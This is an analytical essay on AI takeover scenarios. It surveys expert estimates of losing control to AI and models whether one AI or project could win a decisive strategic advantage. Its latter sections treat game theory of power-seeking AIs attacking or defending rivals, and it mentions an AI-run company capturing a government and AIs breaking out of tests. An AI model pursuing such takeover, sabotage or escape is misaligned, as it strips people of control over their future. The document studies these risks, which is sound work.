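
These results are dated, since the survey took place more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Even then, some 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single-superintelligence scenario since entering the field, though this may only mean that they had come to expect some other catastrophe first. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), another survey of people in the field, found that takeover by unaligned AI was still the most common account of how a disaster might happen, although some respondents put more emphasis on gradual disempowerment and the collapse of institutions.

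### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys have covered related questions, but they don't settle which scenarios experts find most plausible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) noted a lack of data on this. Its survey found that many AI experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least worried. If someone has never come across the production web, their estimate of total risk doesn't show how likely they would think that scenario is.

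The best-known question in the field combines the possible outcomes. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered. Two researchers could both answer 5% even if one fears a sudden mass killing and the other fears a comfortable loss of influence.

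The *Public Event* paper asked the audience at a Harvard event a slightly different version of the question and got a mean of 50.5% before the discussion started. It is hard to know what caused the difference, because the audience had chosen to attend, AI had advanced in the meantime, and the question and answer format had changed. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, reports in its methods *FAQ* that answers shift with apparently unimportant changes in wording, so it asks some questions in several ways.

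A survey of American national security practitioners comes closer to separating gradual loss from other dangers. In *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), 39% of the 111 respondents put humans gradually ceding agency to AI among the top three threats, while 72% chose misuse by adversaries. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. That question covered every way of losing control. In the foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the think tank director Philip Reiner write that the national security community cannot agree on what form a loss of control would take, or whether anyone would see it before it mattered.

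The respondents were recruited through professional networks and recommendations, so the sample may lean towards people who already consider AI important. They also answered before 15 July 2026, shortly ahead of a series of disclosures about AI models that had broken out of their tests and acted on real systems, so their opinions may have changed since.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, distinguishes scenarios by the speed of AI progress but not by the number of AI systems involved. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid.

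The slow and rapid cases also differ in what AI can do by 2030. In the slow case it is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. Forecasters thought faster progress was more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, and that reason would apply whether there was one AI or many. Because the definition depends on deaths, it would not count a takeover that left people alive and comfortable.

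Specialists take both kinds of scenario seriously, and neither has become the consensus. Their opinions cannot establish how often each would happen, because nobody has seen a permanent loss of control to AI and no forecaster has a record of predicting one. A survey could show whether experts think the speed of a loss of control is related to the number of AI systems involved, but someone would have to ask about the two jointly.

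Experts who disagree about how the speed of a takeover relates to the number of AI systems involved can still give identical answers to a survey that asks about speed and number separately. For example, two experts might both put 40% on a fast takeover and 50% on a single winner, given that a takeover happens. The first gives 30% to a fast takeover by one system, 10% to a fast one by several, 20% to a slow one by one system and 40% to a slow one by many, so one system wins in three-quarters of fast cases but only a third of slow ones. The second gives the same four outcomes 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%, so one system wins half the time at either speed.

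## Models of whether faster progress favours the leader

Bostrom argues that a fast takeoff favours a single winner because the leader is more likely to finish before the next project begins its own takeoff. According to Grace's summary of his fifth chapter, the leading project in some past technology races was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Suppose the lead is six months. If a takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes long before the second project begins. If it lasts twenty years, the second project begins when the leader is only a fortieth of the way through.

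The same delay between projects can give the leader a larger advantage when progress is faster. Suppose a takeoff consists of twelve doublings of capability, and the second project is three months behind. At one doubling a month, the takeoff lasts a year and the second project stays three doublings behind, so the leader is eight times as capable. At one doubling a week, the leader finishes in twelve weeks and is then about 4,000 times as capable as the second project, which has not yet started.

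This comparison leaves out anything the second project learns from the first. Bostrom expected that even a rival watching the leader closely would need months to change its approach. A reader in Grace's group asked why a government with access to the leader's code could not just run it. Another replied that the government might be slow to realise its own technology would lose, and that the code might not suit its computers.

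Christiano thought that a small group would usually sell or lease a new technology, because it is worth more when more people use it. Even in wartime, he expected allies to share technology until only a handful of factions were left. Grace gave the example of a lone inventor of writing, who would probably have been wrong to keep it secret in the hope of taking over the world.

### A slow takeoff with one winner

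Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could win without a sudden jump in capability. He accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, with many projects competing. Even so, he gave at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

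His historical evidence was about the advantage of being thirty years ahead. Applying Elo ratings to countries, he guessed that the Germany of 1939 stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, which would give it roughly a 90% chance of winning a war between them. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were soon made obsolete by newer ships. Pilots in a dogfight against planes thirty years older would keep winning until they ran out of ammunition. These are guesses about wars that never happened, and a country that could sink every fleet would not necessarily be able to govern every other country.

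Kokotajlo also thought that for much of earlier history, a 30-year lead would not have been enough. The lead a conqueror needs therefore seemed to shrink as technology sped up. If 30 years was enough in the industrial era, then a lead of three years should be enough when technology advances 10 times faster, and about four months when it advances 100 times faster.

He also pointed to small, technologically advanced nations that had beaten huge empires. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, part of a history textbook, describes how a small Spanish force ambushed and captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa while he had some 40,000 soldiers nearby. Historians credit the Spaniards' boldness, guns and horses, but also divisions within the empires. Disease helped too, although Kokotajlo notes that it did not help Europeans in Asia.

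The conquistadors are good evidence that a small force can topple a large state. They are much weaker evidence of how long a lead it needs to do so, because the Incas had no iron weapons or horses and were much more than thirty years behind Spain in military technology.

Hanson objected that to get so far ahead, one project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which projects can either publish their discoveries or hoard them. Suppose ten companies each make 100 discoveries a year, and nine publish everything while the tenth publishes nothing. After a year, each of the nine can use 900 discoveries. The tenth can use all 1,000, so it leads despite having made only 100 of them.

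Hoarding secrets works only if they don't leak and the company can afford not to sell them. Kokotajlo expected leaks to become only slightly more common than they were in 2019, because the people and institutions involved would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its own bomb four years later than the United States. A company might also be able to do without the sales, since investors had already supported AI companies through years of losses.

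England tried something similar during the Industrial Revolution by banning the export of its new technology, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought that a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project, and that an AI project would need to keep its secrets for only a few years.

In his scenario, the leading AI companies stop publishing and rely on investment or government money. The front-runner starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he started with, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, so he must have assumed that progress had sped up further by then. Much of the 5-to-50-year range is below the 30 years he thought a conqueror needed.

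Other projects might unite against the leader, much as countries can refuse to trade with a dangerous neighbour. Kokotajlo thought uniting would be harder in AI research, which depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. If a coalition managed to share its research, he would count it as another project that might win.

### Why Kokotajlo withdrew the argument

By January 2021, Kokotajlo had found what he called a big mistake in his argument. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A project with 100 ideas that nobody else has is a year ahead if its rivals can produce 100 ideas a year, but only a tenth of a year ahead if they can produce 1,000.

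He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time is still three seconds when they reach full speed. The same happens if every project hoards all its ideas. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks a lot.

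Some accounts of AI competition do not distinguish the leader's lead in capability from its lead in time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a view on which, once AI does most AI research, any gap in capability between the leader and the rest can only grow. This may be true even while the time the rest need to reach the leader's present capability stays the same or falls.

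Faster progress also reduces the lead a project needs, so the leader's lead has to be compared with the lead it needs. Let *H* be the number of ideas the leader has hoarded, *R* the number it needs for a decisive advantage, and *r* the number its rivals can produce in a year. The leader is *H*/*r* years ahead and needs to be *R*/*r* years ahead, so it has *H*/*R* of the lead it needs, and *r* cancels out. With 100 hoarded ideas, 3,000 needed and rivals producing 100 a year, the leader is one year ahead and needs to be 30 years ahead. If everyone works ten times as fast, it is a tenth of a year ahead and needs to be three years ahead, so it still has a thirtieth of the lead it needs.

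Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He still thought a single winner was possible, since a corporation doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. He also pointed out that small groups often gain control of large ones, and suggested that a company run by its own AI might take over the American government through lobbying and activism.

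Martin, who compared takeover scenarios with Clarke, makes the related point that a group can start with little power and still become dominant. Hitler had a tiny share of the world's output in 1920, but twenty years later he controlled much of Europe. His example counts against the economic view, on which a project would seem to need a large share of the world's output or computing power before it could defeat everyone else.

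### How much diffusion speeds up

Faster progress leaves the chance of a single winner unchanged only if ideas also spread faster by the same factor. Martin argues that they probably would not, because leaks, theft and copying depend partly on people and institutions that AI cannot easily speed up. Faster progress should therefore make a single winner more likely, though he considers the size of the effect highly uncertain.

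Suppose the leader discovers 100 ideas a year, and its rivals discover none themselves but obtain each of the leader's ideas a year later. A decisive advantage again takes 3,000 ideas.

| Research speed | Diffusion speed | Ideas only the leader has | Lead held | Lead needed | Share of lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 100 | 1 year | 30 years | 3% |
| 10 times | 10 times | 100 | 0.1 years | 3 years | 3% |
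| 10 times | Twice | 500 | 0.5 years | 3 years | 17% |
| 10 times | Normal | 1,000 | 1 year | 3 years | 33% |
| 100 times | Normal | 10,000 | 1 year | 0.3 years | 333% |

In the last row, the leader has more than three times the advantage it needs, even though its rivals are no further behind in calendar time than at the start. Kokotajlo agreed that leaks would probably speed up less than technology, but was unsure whether this would be enough for his original argument to hold. He predicted only that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier technological revolutions.

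Rivals also do research of their own, which the table ignores. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics paper about pausing AI development, allows for both. The follower's monthly progress is *a* + *δG*, where *a* is its own research, *G* is the gap in capability between it and the leader, and *δ* is the share of that gap it closes each month by copying. If the leader progresses at a steady speed *ν*, the gap settles at

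*G*\* = (*ν* − *a*) / *δ*

Suppose that each month the leader gains 2 points of capability, the follower gains half a point from its own research, and copying closes a tenth of the gap. The gap settles at 15 points, which puts the follower seven and a half months behind. If all three processes become ten times as fast, the gap is still 15 points, but the delay falls to about three weeks. If research becomes ten times as fast but copying doesn't speed up, the delay stays at seven and a half months and the gap grows to 150 points.

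The model also shows why a follower's delay is a poor guide to how soon it could catch up. If the leader stopped, the follower would have less to copy as it got closer and would have to rely more on its own research. In this example, it would take about fourteen months to close a seven-and-a-half-month gap.

Gan's main calculation assumes a follower that is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. These delays imply that about 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from diffusion. Nobody has measured this share; Gan derived it from the two delays, which came from an example by the AI Futures Project. In a simpler version of the calculation, a four-month lead would imply 94% and an eight-month lead 58%. The followers that depend most on copying would also lose the most if the leader kept its work secret.

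### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether a country could become dominant through economic growth, without considering military force. Large economies have long grown roughly exponentially, so a country with eight times another's output stays eight times larger if both grow at the same rate. Davidson thinks this would change after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can automate both mental and physical work. Countries could then turn output into more workers, who would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

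His illustration uses the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is an economy's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets how strongly size increases growth. At any moment the growth rate is *k* times current output, so larger economies grow faster. With two blocs that start with outputs of 60 and 40, and *k* = 0.001, the results are:

| Time | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
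|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula gives the larger bloc infinite output soon after time 16, so real growth would have to slow before then. Faster growth brings the outcome forward but does not change which bloc wins. If *k* doubles, for example, the larger bloc reaches 86% at time 7.5 instead of 15.

The two blocs also behave like Kokotajlo's cars. The smaller bloc takes about 8.3 units of time to grow from 40 to 60, then follows the larger bloc's path with that delay. If *k* doubles, the delay halves. A bloc can therefore stay the same number of years behind, or even fewer, while its share of world output falls towards zero.

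Davidson then considers what the formula leaves out, beginning with trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the countries producing the rest traded with one another and grew as a single economy, they would outgrow it, and with the same *k* the American share would fall to about 1% by time 13. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

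AI might raise one country's share of world output above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. Multiplying its current share of a quarter by eight would give an impossible 200%, but the estimate makes sense if the increase applies to the ratio between American output and everyone else's. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a share of 73%. The British precedent is limited because Britain never came close to producing half of the world's output, and its technology spread abroad despite export bans. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

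The leader would also struggle to be self-sufficient, because no country can make everything it needs. Semiconductors are an extreme case. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories need, and if the United States cut itself off from trade, it would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half if its output fell by no greater a proportion than that of other countries.

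Here faster growth does help the leader, because it shortens the recovery from isolation. An economy whose output falls to a third needs about 1.6 doublings to recover. At the recent pace of about one doubling every 30 years, that would take almost half a century. With a doubling every year it would take nineteen months, and with a doubling every week about eleven days. A leader could also cut its ties gradually, or use the threat of isolation to negotiate better terms of trade.

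Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that others had developed. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made it much easier for others to build similar systems, even though OpenAI did not explain how it had built o1. Customers who buy access to an AI can train their own models on its output, and buyers of robots can take them apart.

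The leading country's own companies would also want to spread the technology. AI that can do mental work is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI to tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories. If several American companies competed to sell this service, the German firms might keep most of the profits. The American government could forbid such sales, but this would make the country poorer in the short run, and its companies might lose the customers to China.

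Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks the most likely scenario is that the United States and its allies extend their chip export restrictions to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also do it.

Members of a winning bloc also risk being left behind later. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Partners who foresee this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that, within a single country, the government could prevent a split.

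An economic lead might also be temporary, since the leader would eventually run out of technology to discover and others could catch up. Davidson suggests the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would be very hard to overtake.

A leader whose economy outgrew the rest of the world's might still be unable to dominate it. A researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Davidson that the American economy is already about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot impose its will on North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he should have discussed this, but thought that such a large economic advantage would eventually give the leader the technology to disarm a nuclear-armed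 country.

Even a world dominated by one country could contain many AI systems working for competing companies. The country's rise would end in a single-agent seizure only if one AI gained control of the country.

### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks a company is less likely to do this than a country, but still finds it "strikingly plausible". A company might be the first to automate AI research, pull ahead, and use its lead to buy most of the world's AI chips. It would then have nearly all the world's mental labour but would still need factories, machines and robots.

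The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. Suppose the leading AI company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before another company catches up in AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion by the end of that lead. Davidson estimates that capital would double only about once a year just after AGI, so the company would need more than eight years to overtake the rest of the world. He later decided that he should have counted from the end of the explosion in AI software, when the company's AI would be far better at designing robots. This made overtaking the rest of the world during the lead look more plausible, though he would still bet against it.

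The company's advantage depends on how much its factories grow before its rivals catch up in AI. If factory growth and the rivals' progress both became ten times as fast, the company would be no better off. It gains if its factory growth speeds up more than its rivals' progress does. A company could also stop diffusion more easily than a country could, since one management decides what it sells. But the government would have good reason to intervene before a private firm became an industrial power.

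### Leaks once AI does the research

Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that diffusion would largely stop mattering during an intelligence explosion, because people would still copy technology at a human pace while the leader's AIs invented it much faster. If the leader were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, it would make 25 years of normal progress in the three months a rival needed to take apart and reproduce a new product.

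He also expected secrets to become easier to keep. Once AIs had replaced the human researchers, rivals would have nobody with the important knowledge to bribe or recruit, and could not place a human spy in the workforce. The leader's AI would also be better at defending its computers than its rivals' AI was at breaking in.

Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they accounted for only a small part of diffusion. Companies reveal much more through what they sell and publish, as OpenAI did with o1. He also saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying, since companies that copy have the same kind of help and start with more clues.

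Davidson and Kokotajlo were imagining different situations. Davidson assumed that other countries would have AI nearly as good as the leader's, perhaps because the leader's own companies sold it to them. Kokotajlo assumed that other countries would lack such AI for some months. He estimated that in a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*, an AI project six months behind the leader would do research about 100 times more slowly. Davidson conceded that reverse engineering might well be too slow in that case.

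He still doubted that the advantage would last, because progress in AI software would eventually slow down and the others would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If factories and robots still had many years of growth ahead by then, the others would have time to catch up. Suppliers such as ASML could also refuse a bad deal and wait six months for a second AI company to make a better offer. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy from ASML's own suppliers, persuade or bribe its staff, or sabotage the second AI company in the meantime.

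Kokotajlo suggested that even a country the size of Israel could outgrow everyone else from a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He then noticed that America would probably catch up quickly if it had more than ten times Israel's computing power.

### Does one winner need an intelligence explosion?

Thomas Larsen, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, thinks that several powers would last mainly if AI research never accelerates sharply, even after AI does most of it. If research does accelerate, he expects one AI to pull ahead, whether or not AI has already changed the economy. A takeoff could then be gradual for years and still end with a single winner, because small differences in research ability would compound.

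How quickly a lead grows depends on the type of growth. If two projects grow exponentially and one has a 10% higher growth rate, it is only about twice as capable by the time the other has grown a thousandfold. The gap widens much faster if growth itself accelerates, as in Davidson's formula. Larsen considers a world without such acceleration unlikely, because running an AI takes little computing power compared with training it, so developers could put huge numbers of copies to work on research. One reader suggested that advanced AIs might instead agree to delay building their successors, because they could not be sure of the successors' goals, and that several of these AIs might then coexist.

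Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reviewed the evidence on whether research would accelerate. Much depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. After full automation, better AI provides more and better researchers, but discoveries also become harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

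Shortages of computing power or data, or tasks that AI cannot do, could prevent this. Chan and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion could turn a country's modest military lead into a decisive one, and that diffusion could help preserve existing checks on power.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, found that one economy could also pull away from another without an intelligence explosion. In the model, two economies compete on AI technology, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The leader learns from widespread use how to improve its AI, and spends the profits on more hardware. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions. In some, diffusion and the difficulty of expanding quickly let the follower catch up, while in others a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance. The model assumes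 that AI can fully replace human workers and stays under human control.

Faster progress could turn a shrinking lead into a growing one by speeding up the leader's growth more than copying. Suppose that profits and experience would widen the leader's advantage by 20% a year, while copying would narrow it by 30%, so that it shrinks by 10% a year overall. If both processes became five times as fast, the advantage would shrink by 50% a year. But if profits and experience widened it five times as fast and copying narrowed it only twice as fast, the advantage would grow by 40% a year.

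In Sytsma's simulations, the follower's efforts achieved much more if it acted early, while the gap was still small. Later action could sometimes delay or prevent the leader's dominance when that dominance came from profits and investment, but it generally did little once an intelligence explosion was under way.

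## A model of attack, defence and delay between rival AIs

An AI can use its lead to disable a rival only if it acts before the rival has protected itself. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this race in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*. They ask how likely it is that one AI ends up in charge, given that somebody builds at least one capable, power-seeking AI. In the simplest version of their model, the length of the takeoff does not affect this probability.

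### Who finishes first

The model has two AIs, a leader and a follower. The leader attacks as soon as it can, because a rival might later interfere with its plans. The follower expects this and sets up a defence as soon as it can. An attack permanently disables an AI that has no completed defence, and always fails against one that has. The outcome depends on four lengths of time:

- *Takeoff time* (*T*) runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and is able to attack or defend.
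- *Lag time* (*L*) is the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- *Attack time* (*A*) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- *Defence time* (*D*) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

If we count from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes at time *T* + *A*. The follower starts later, so its defence is ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader wins if

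*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

*A* < *L* + *D*

Suppose an attack takes 10 days and a defence takes 5. If the follower is 60 days behind, its defence would be ready 65 days after the leader starts its attack, so the leader wins. If the follower is only 3 days behind, its defence is ready after 8 days, two days before the attack comes, and both survive. That two-day margin is the same whether takeoff lasts a week or 1,000 days. Counting from the start of takeoff, the defence is ready on day 15 and the attack comes on day 17 with the one-week takeoff, and they come on days 1,008 and 1,010 with the 1,000-day takeoff.

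The rule favours the leader because the follower must defend quickly enough to make up for its late start. If defending takes longer than attacking, the follower loses no matter how close behind it is.

### When takeoff speed matters after all

The cancellation requires both AIs to have equally long takeoffs. If they do not, the difference between them counts as extra lag:

*A* < *L* + *D* + (follower's takeoff time − leader's takeoff time)

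Suppose the follower's takeoff takes 10% longer than the leader's, perhaps because its developers put more work into alignment. With a 3-day initial lag, if the leader's takeoff lasts 10 days, the follower falls another day behind but still defends itself in time. If the leader's takeoff lasts 100 days, the follower falls another ten days behind and the leader wins. In this example, a slower takeoff produces a single winner, contrary to what most people expect.

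The usual expectation holds if the follower is 10% quicker, perhaps because it can copy the leader. A leader that starts 60 days ahead then wins if its takeoff lasts 100 days. If its takeoff lasts 600 days, the follower catches up fully and both survive.

The cancellation also requires that the other three times stay the same when takeoff speed changes. This seems unlikely, because whatever makes AIs improve faster could also make them fight faster or bring the follower closer to the leader. The table starts from the 3-day case and shows what happens if other things speed up along with takeoff.

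| What becomes twice as fast, besides takeoff | Attack | Lag plus defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 days | 3 + 5 = 8 days | Both survive |
| Attack, defence and the follower's arrival | 5 days | 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 days | Both survive |
| Attack and defence only | 5 days | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 days | The leader wins |

If attack time, defence time and the follower's lag all shrink by the same factor, the outcome stays the same, but if only attack and defence speed up, the leader benefits. Faster progress can also help the follower, since leads tend to shrink in calendar time when everyone speeds up. If a 60-day lag fell to 3 days while an attack still took 10 days, two AIs would survive instead of one.

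In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, attack takes 100 units of time, defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The leader wins by one unit, because the follower's defence is ready only after 101. They then suppose that people restrict the AIs' access to resources, so that attack takes 150 and defence 75. The follower now survives, because its defence is ready after 126. But they keep the lag at 51, although they say elsewhere in the draft that scarce resources would slow AI research in general. If the lag also grew by half, to 76.5, the follower's defence would be ready only after 151.5, and the leader would win again.

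The draft also gives two reasons why a fast takeoff could indirectly favour one winner. AIs that are already very advanced when they begin to act on their own would attack and defend more quickly. And if capability grows in unpredictable jumps, the second AI to make the jump might do so long after the first. "Takeoff" has a narrower meaning here than in Bostrom's book, because it ends once an AI can fight, which might be well before it is superintelligent.

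Bostrom thought that the shape of a takeoff matters as well as its length. In his example, an AI takes nine months to go from human level to driving its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A leader that starts six months ahead becomes strongly superintelligent three months before the follower starts to drive its own improvement. Bostrom concluded that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage. In the simple model, this gap in ability makes no difference by itself, because a completed defence stops any attacker, however capable.

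That is hard to believe of a large gap, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff would matter if the chance of victory depended on relative strength. One formula they suggest gives the leader a chance of

*C*₁^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*)

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the computing power that the leader and the follower put into the conflict, and *m* sets how much an advantage counts. If we use capability instead, with *m* = 1, a leader eight times as capable as the follower wins 89% of the time, and one 4,000 times as capable wins almost always. The same three-month delay can produce either ratio, depending on how fast capability doubles, so takeoff speed matters again.

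### How likely is a single winner?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that the leader would usually win. They draw on cybersecurity research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, although defenders may gain it as investment grows.

Suppose a system has 20 flaws and an attacker needs only one that the defender has not fixed. If each side finds one flaw at random, there is only a one in twenty chance that the defender has fixed the one the attacker found. If each side finds 19, the defender is safe only if both missed the same flaw, again a one in twenty chance. In this example, extra effort hardly helps the defender until it has found all 20 flaws, at which point it is safe. A very capable AI might be able to check its own software that thoroughly, and its developers could do some of the checking before release.

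The draft also shows how to turn guesses about the times into a probability. Suppose someone expects the lag to last months and both attack and defence to take days, with defence probably quicker. They might give a 90% chance that the lag is the longest of the three times and a 2% chance that defence is. The leader wins in both cases, so the chance of a single winner is at least 92%. In the remaining 8%, attack takes the longest, and the leader wins only if attack takes less time than the lag and defence combined.

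The 0.92 is an illustration, and nearly all of it comes from assuming that the lag is much longer than an attack. Another example in the draft has an average attack time of 30, a lag of 15 and a defence time of 3, with modest uncertainty about each, and gives a chance of a single winner of about 0.3%. Both results follow correctly from the same rule, so we need evidence about the times to judge which is closer to the truth.

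### If the AIs can choose whether to attack

The leader in the simple model attacks automatically. In a more realistic version, it compares what it might gain with what it might lose. If *p* is its estimate of the chance of success, it attacks when

*p* × (value of winning) + (1 − *p*) × (value of failing) > (value of not attacking)

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader and living alongside its rival is worth 60. A failed attack is worth only 20, because the rival retaliates or refuses to trade. The leader then attacks if it thinks its chance of success is above 50%. If a failed attack were also worth 60, the leader would attack whenever it thought it had any chance of success.

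The follower's decision is easier. A successful attack would disable it whether or not it had defended itself, so it loses little by defending if doing so takes few resources. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect leaders to attack and followers to defend unless a failed attack would leave the attacker much worse off. They suggest that developers could make peace more attractive by building AIs that benefit from trading with one another, or that care little about the distant future.

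Letting the leader defend and the follower attack makes little difference. A follower attacking a leader that defends itself would have to overcome the whole lag, so it could win only if *L* + *A* < *D*. This is impossible if an attack takes 10 days and a defence takes 5.

Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more. An AI that might be the follower has less reason to expect its attack to succeed and more reason to fear that somebody will attack it first. Both favour defence, but how strongly depends on whether a defence would work.

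As before, winning is worth 100 and surviving alongside a rival is worth 60. A failed attack is also worth 60, and being disabled is worth 0. An AI that is certain it leads should attack however small *p* is, since it has nothing to lose. But if it thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the follower, and expects its rival to attack, attacking is worth 30 + 20*p* on average, because half the time the rival attacks first and disables it. Defending is worth 60 − 30*p*, because it protects a leader for certain but a follower only if the defence is ready in time. Defending is therefore better if *p* is below 60%, but at 92%, as in the earlier example, attacking is still better. Hiding who is ahead would therefore help most where defences already have a fair chance of success.

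Having more than two rivals also favours defence. To become the only power, an AI must defeat every other one and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had a 92% chance of beating each rival and the results were independent, its chance of beating all of them would be 66% with five rivals and 43% with ten. It would also face more potential attackers, and in the model one completed defence protects it against all of them. If the rivals all ran similar software, the results would not be independent, because a single flaw might expose every one. This is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think variety among AIs would make a single winner less likely.

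This argument depends on the option to defend. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) studied a game in which AI players could only attack or do nothing, and found that adding a third player to the original two raised the share of games ending in war from 65% to 81.3%.

### Would several AIs be safer for people?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that several AIs survive because they think people would be safer. In their example, each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned. People might then keep some influence as part of a coalition, as small countries do in international politics.

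Whether this is better depends on how many allies people would need. Suppose ten equally powerful AIs survive, and the chance that each is aligned doesn't depend on whether the others are.

| Aligned AIs needed for a good outcome | Chance of having at least that many out of ten |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 6 | 0.015% |

Ten AIs would be safer than one if people needed only one or two allies, but more dangerous if they needed three. The thought experiment does not show how many they would need. A small country can survive among larger ones partly because it has something to offer them and because conquering it would take a lot of resources. Perhaps neither would be true of people among superintelligent AIs.

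The table also assumes that alignment succeeds or fails independently in each AI. One reader of the draft thought a world with exactly one friendly AI out of ten was unlikely. Developers tend to use similar methods, and if those methods are inadequate, they may fail everywhere. In the extreme case, all ten AIs are aligned or none is, and the chance of having any allies falls from 65% back to 10%. Such a correlated failure of alignment need not lead to the sudden correlated automation failure that Christiano describes. More varied AIs would be less likely to fail together, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that they could also be harder to align by a single method.

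Several AIs could also harm people by fighting one another. The draft acknowledges that a long war might kill human bystanders, and that if such wars were likely enough, people might be safer with a single AI. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) adds that even two aligned AIs might fight if their goals differed slightly or they competed for the same resources.

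If the AIs make peace instead, people may lose the benefit of having several. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AIs cannot avoid conflict by bargaining. They rely on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties may still fight if they have reasons to lie about their strength or cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. If a follower gave up resources in exchange for peace, the leader would be just as able to attack later, and perhaps more able.

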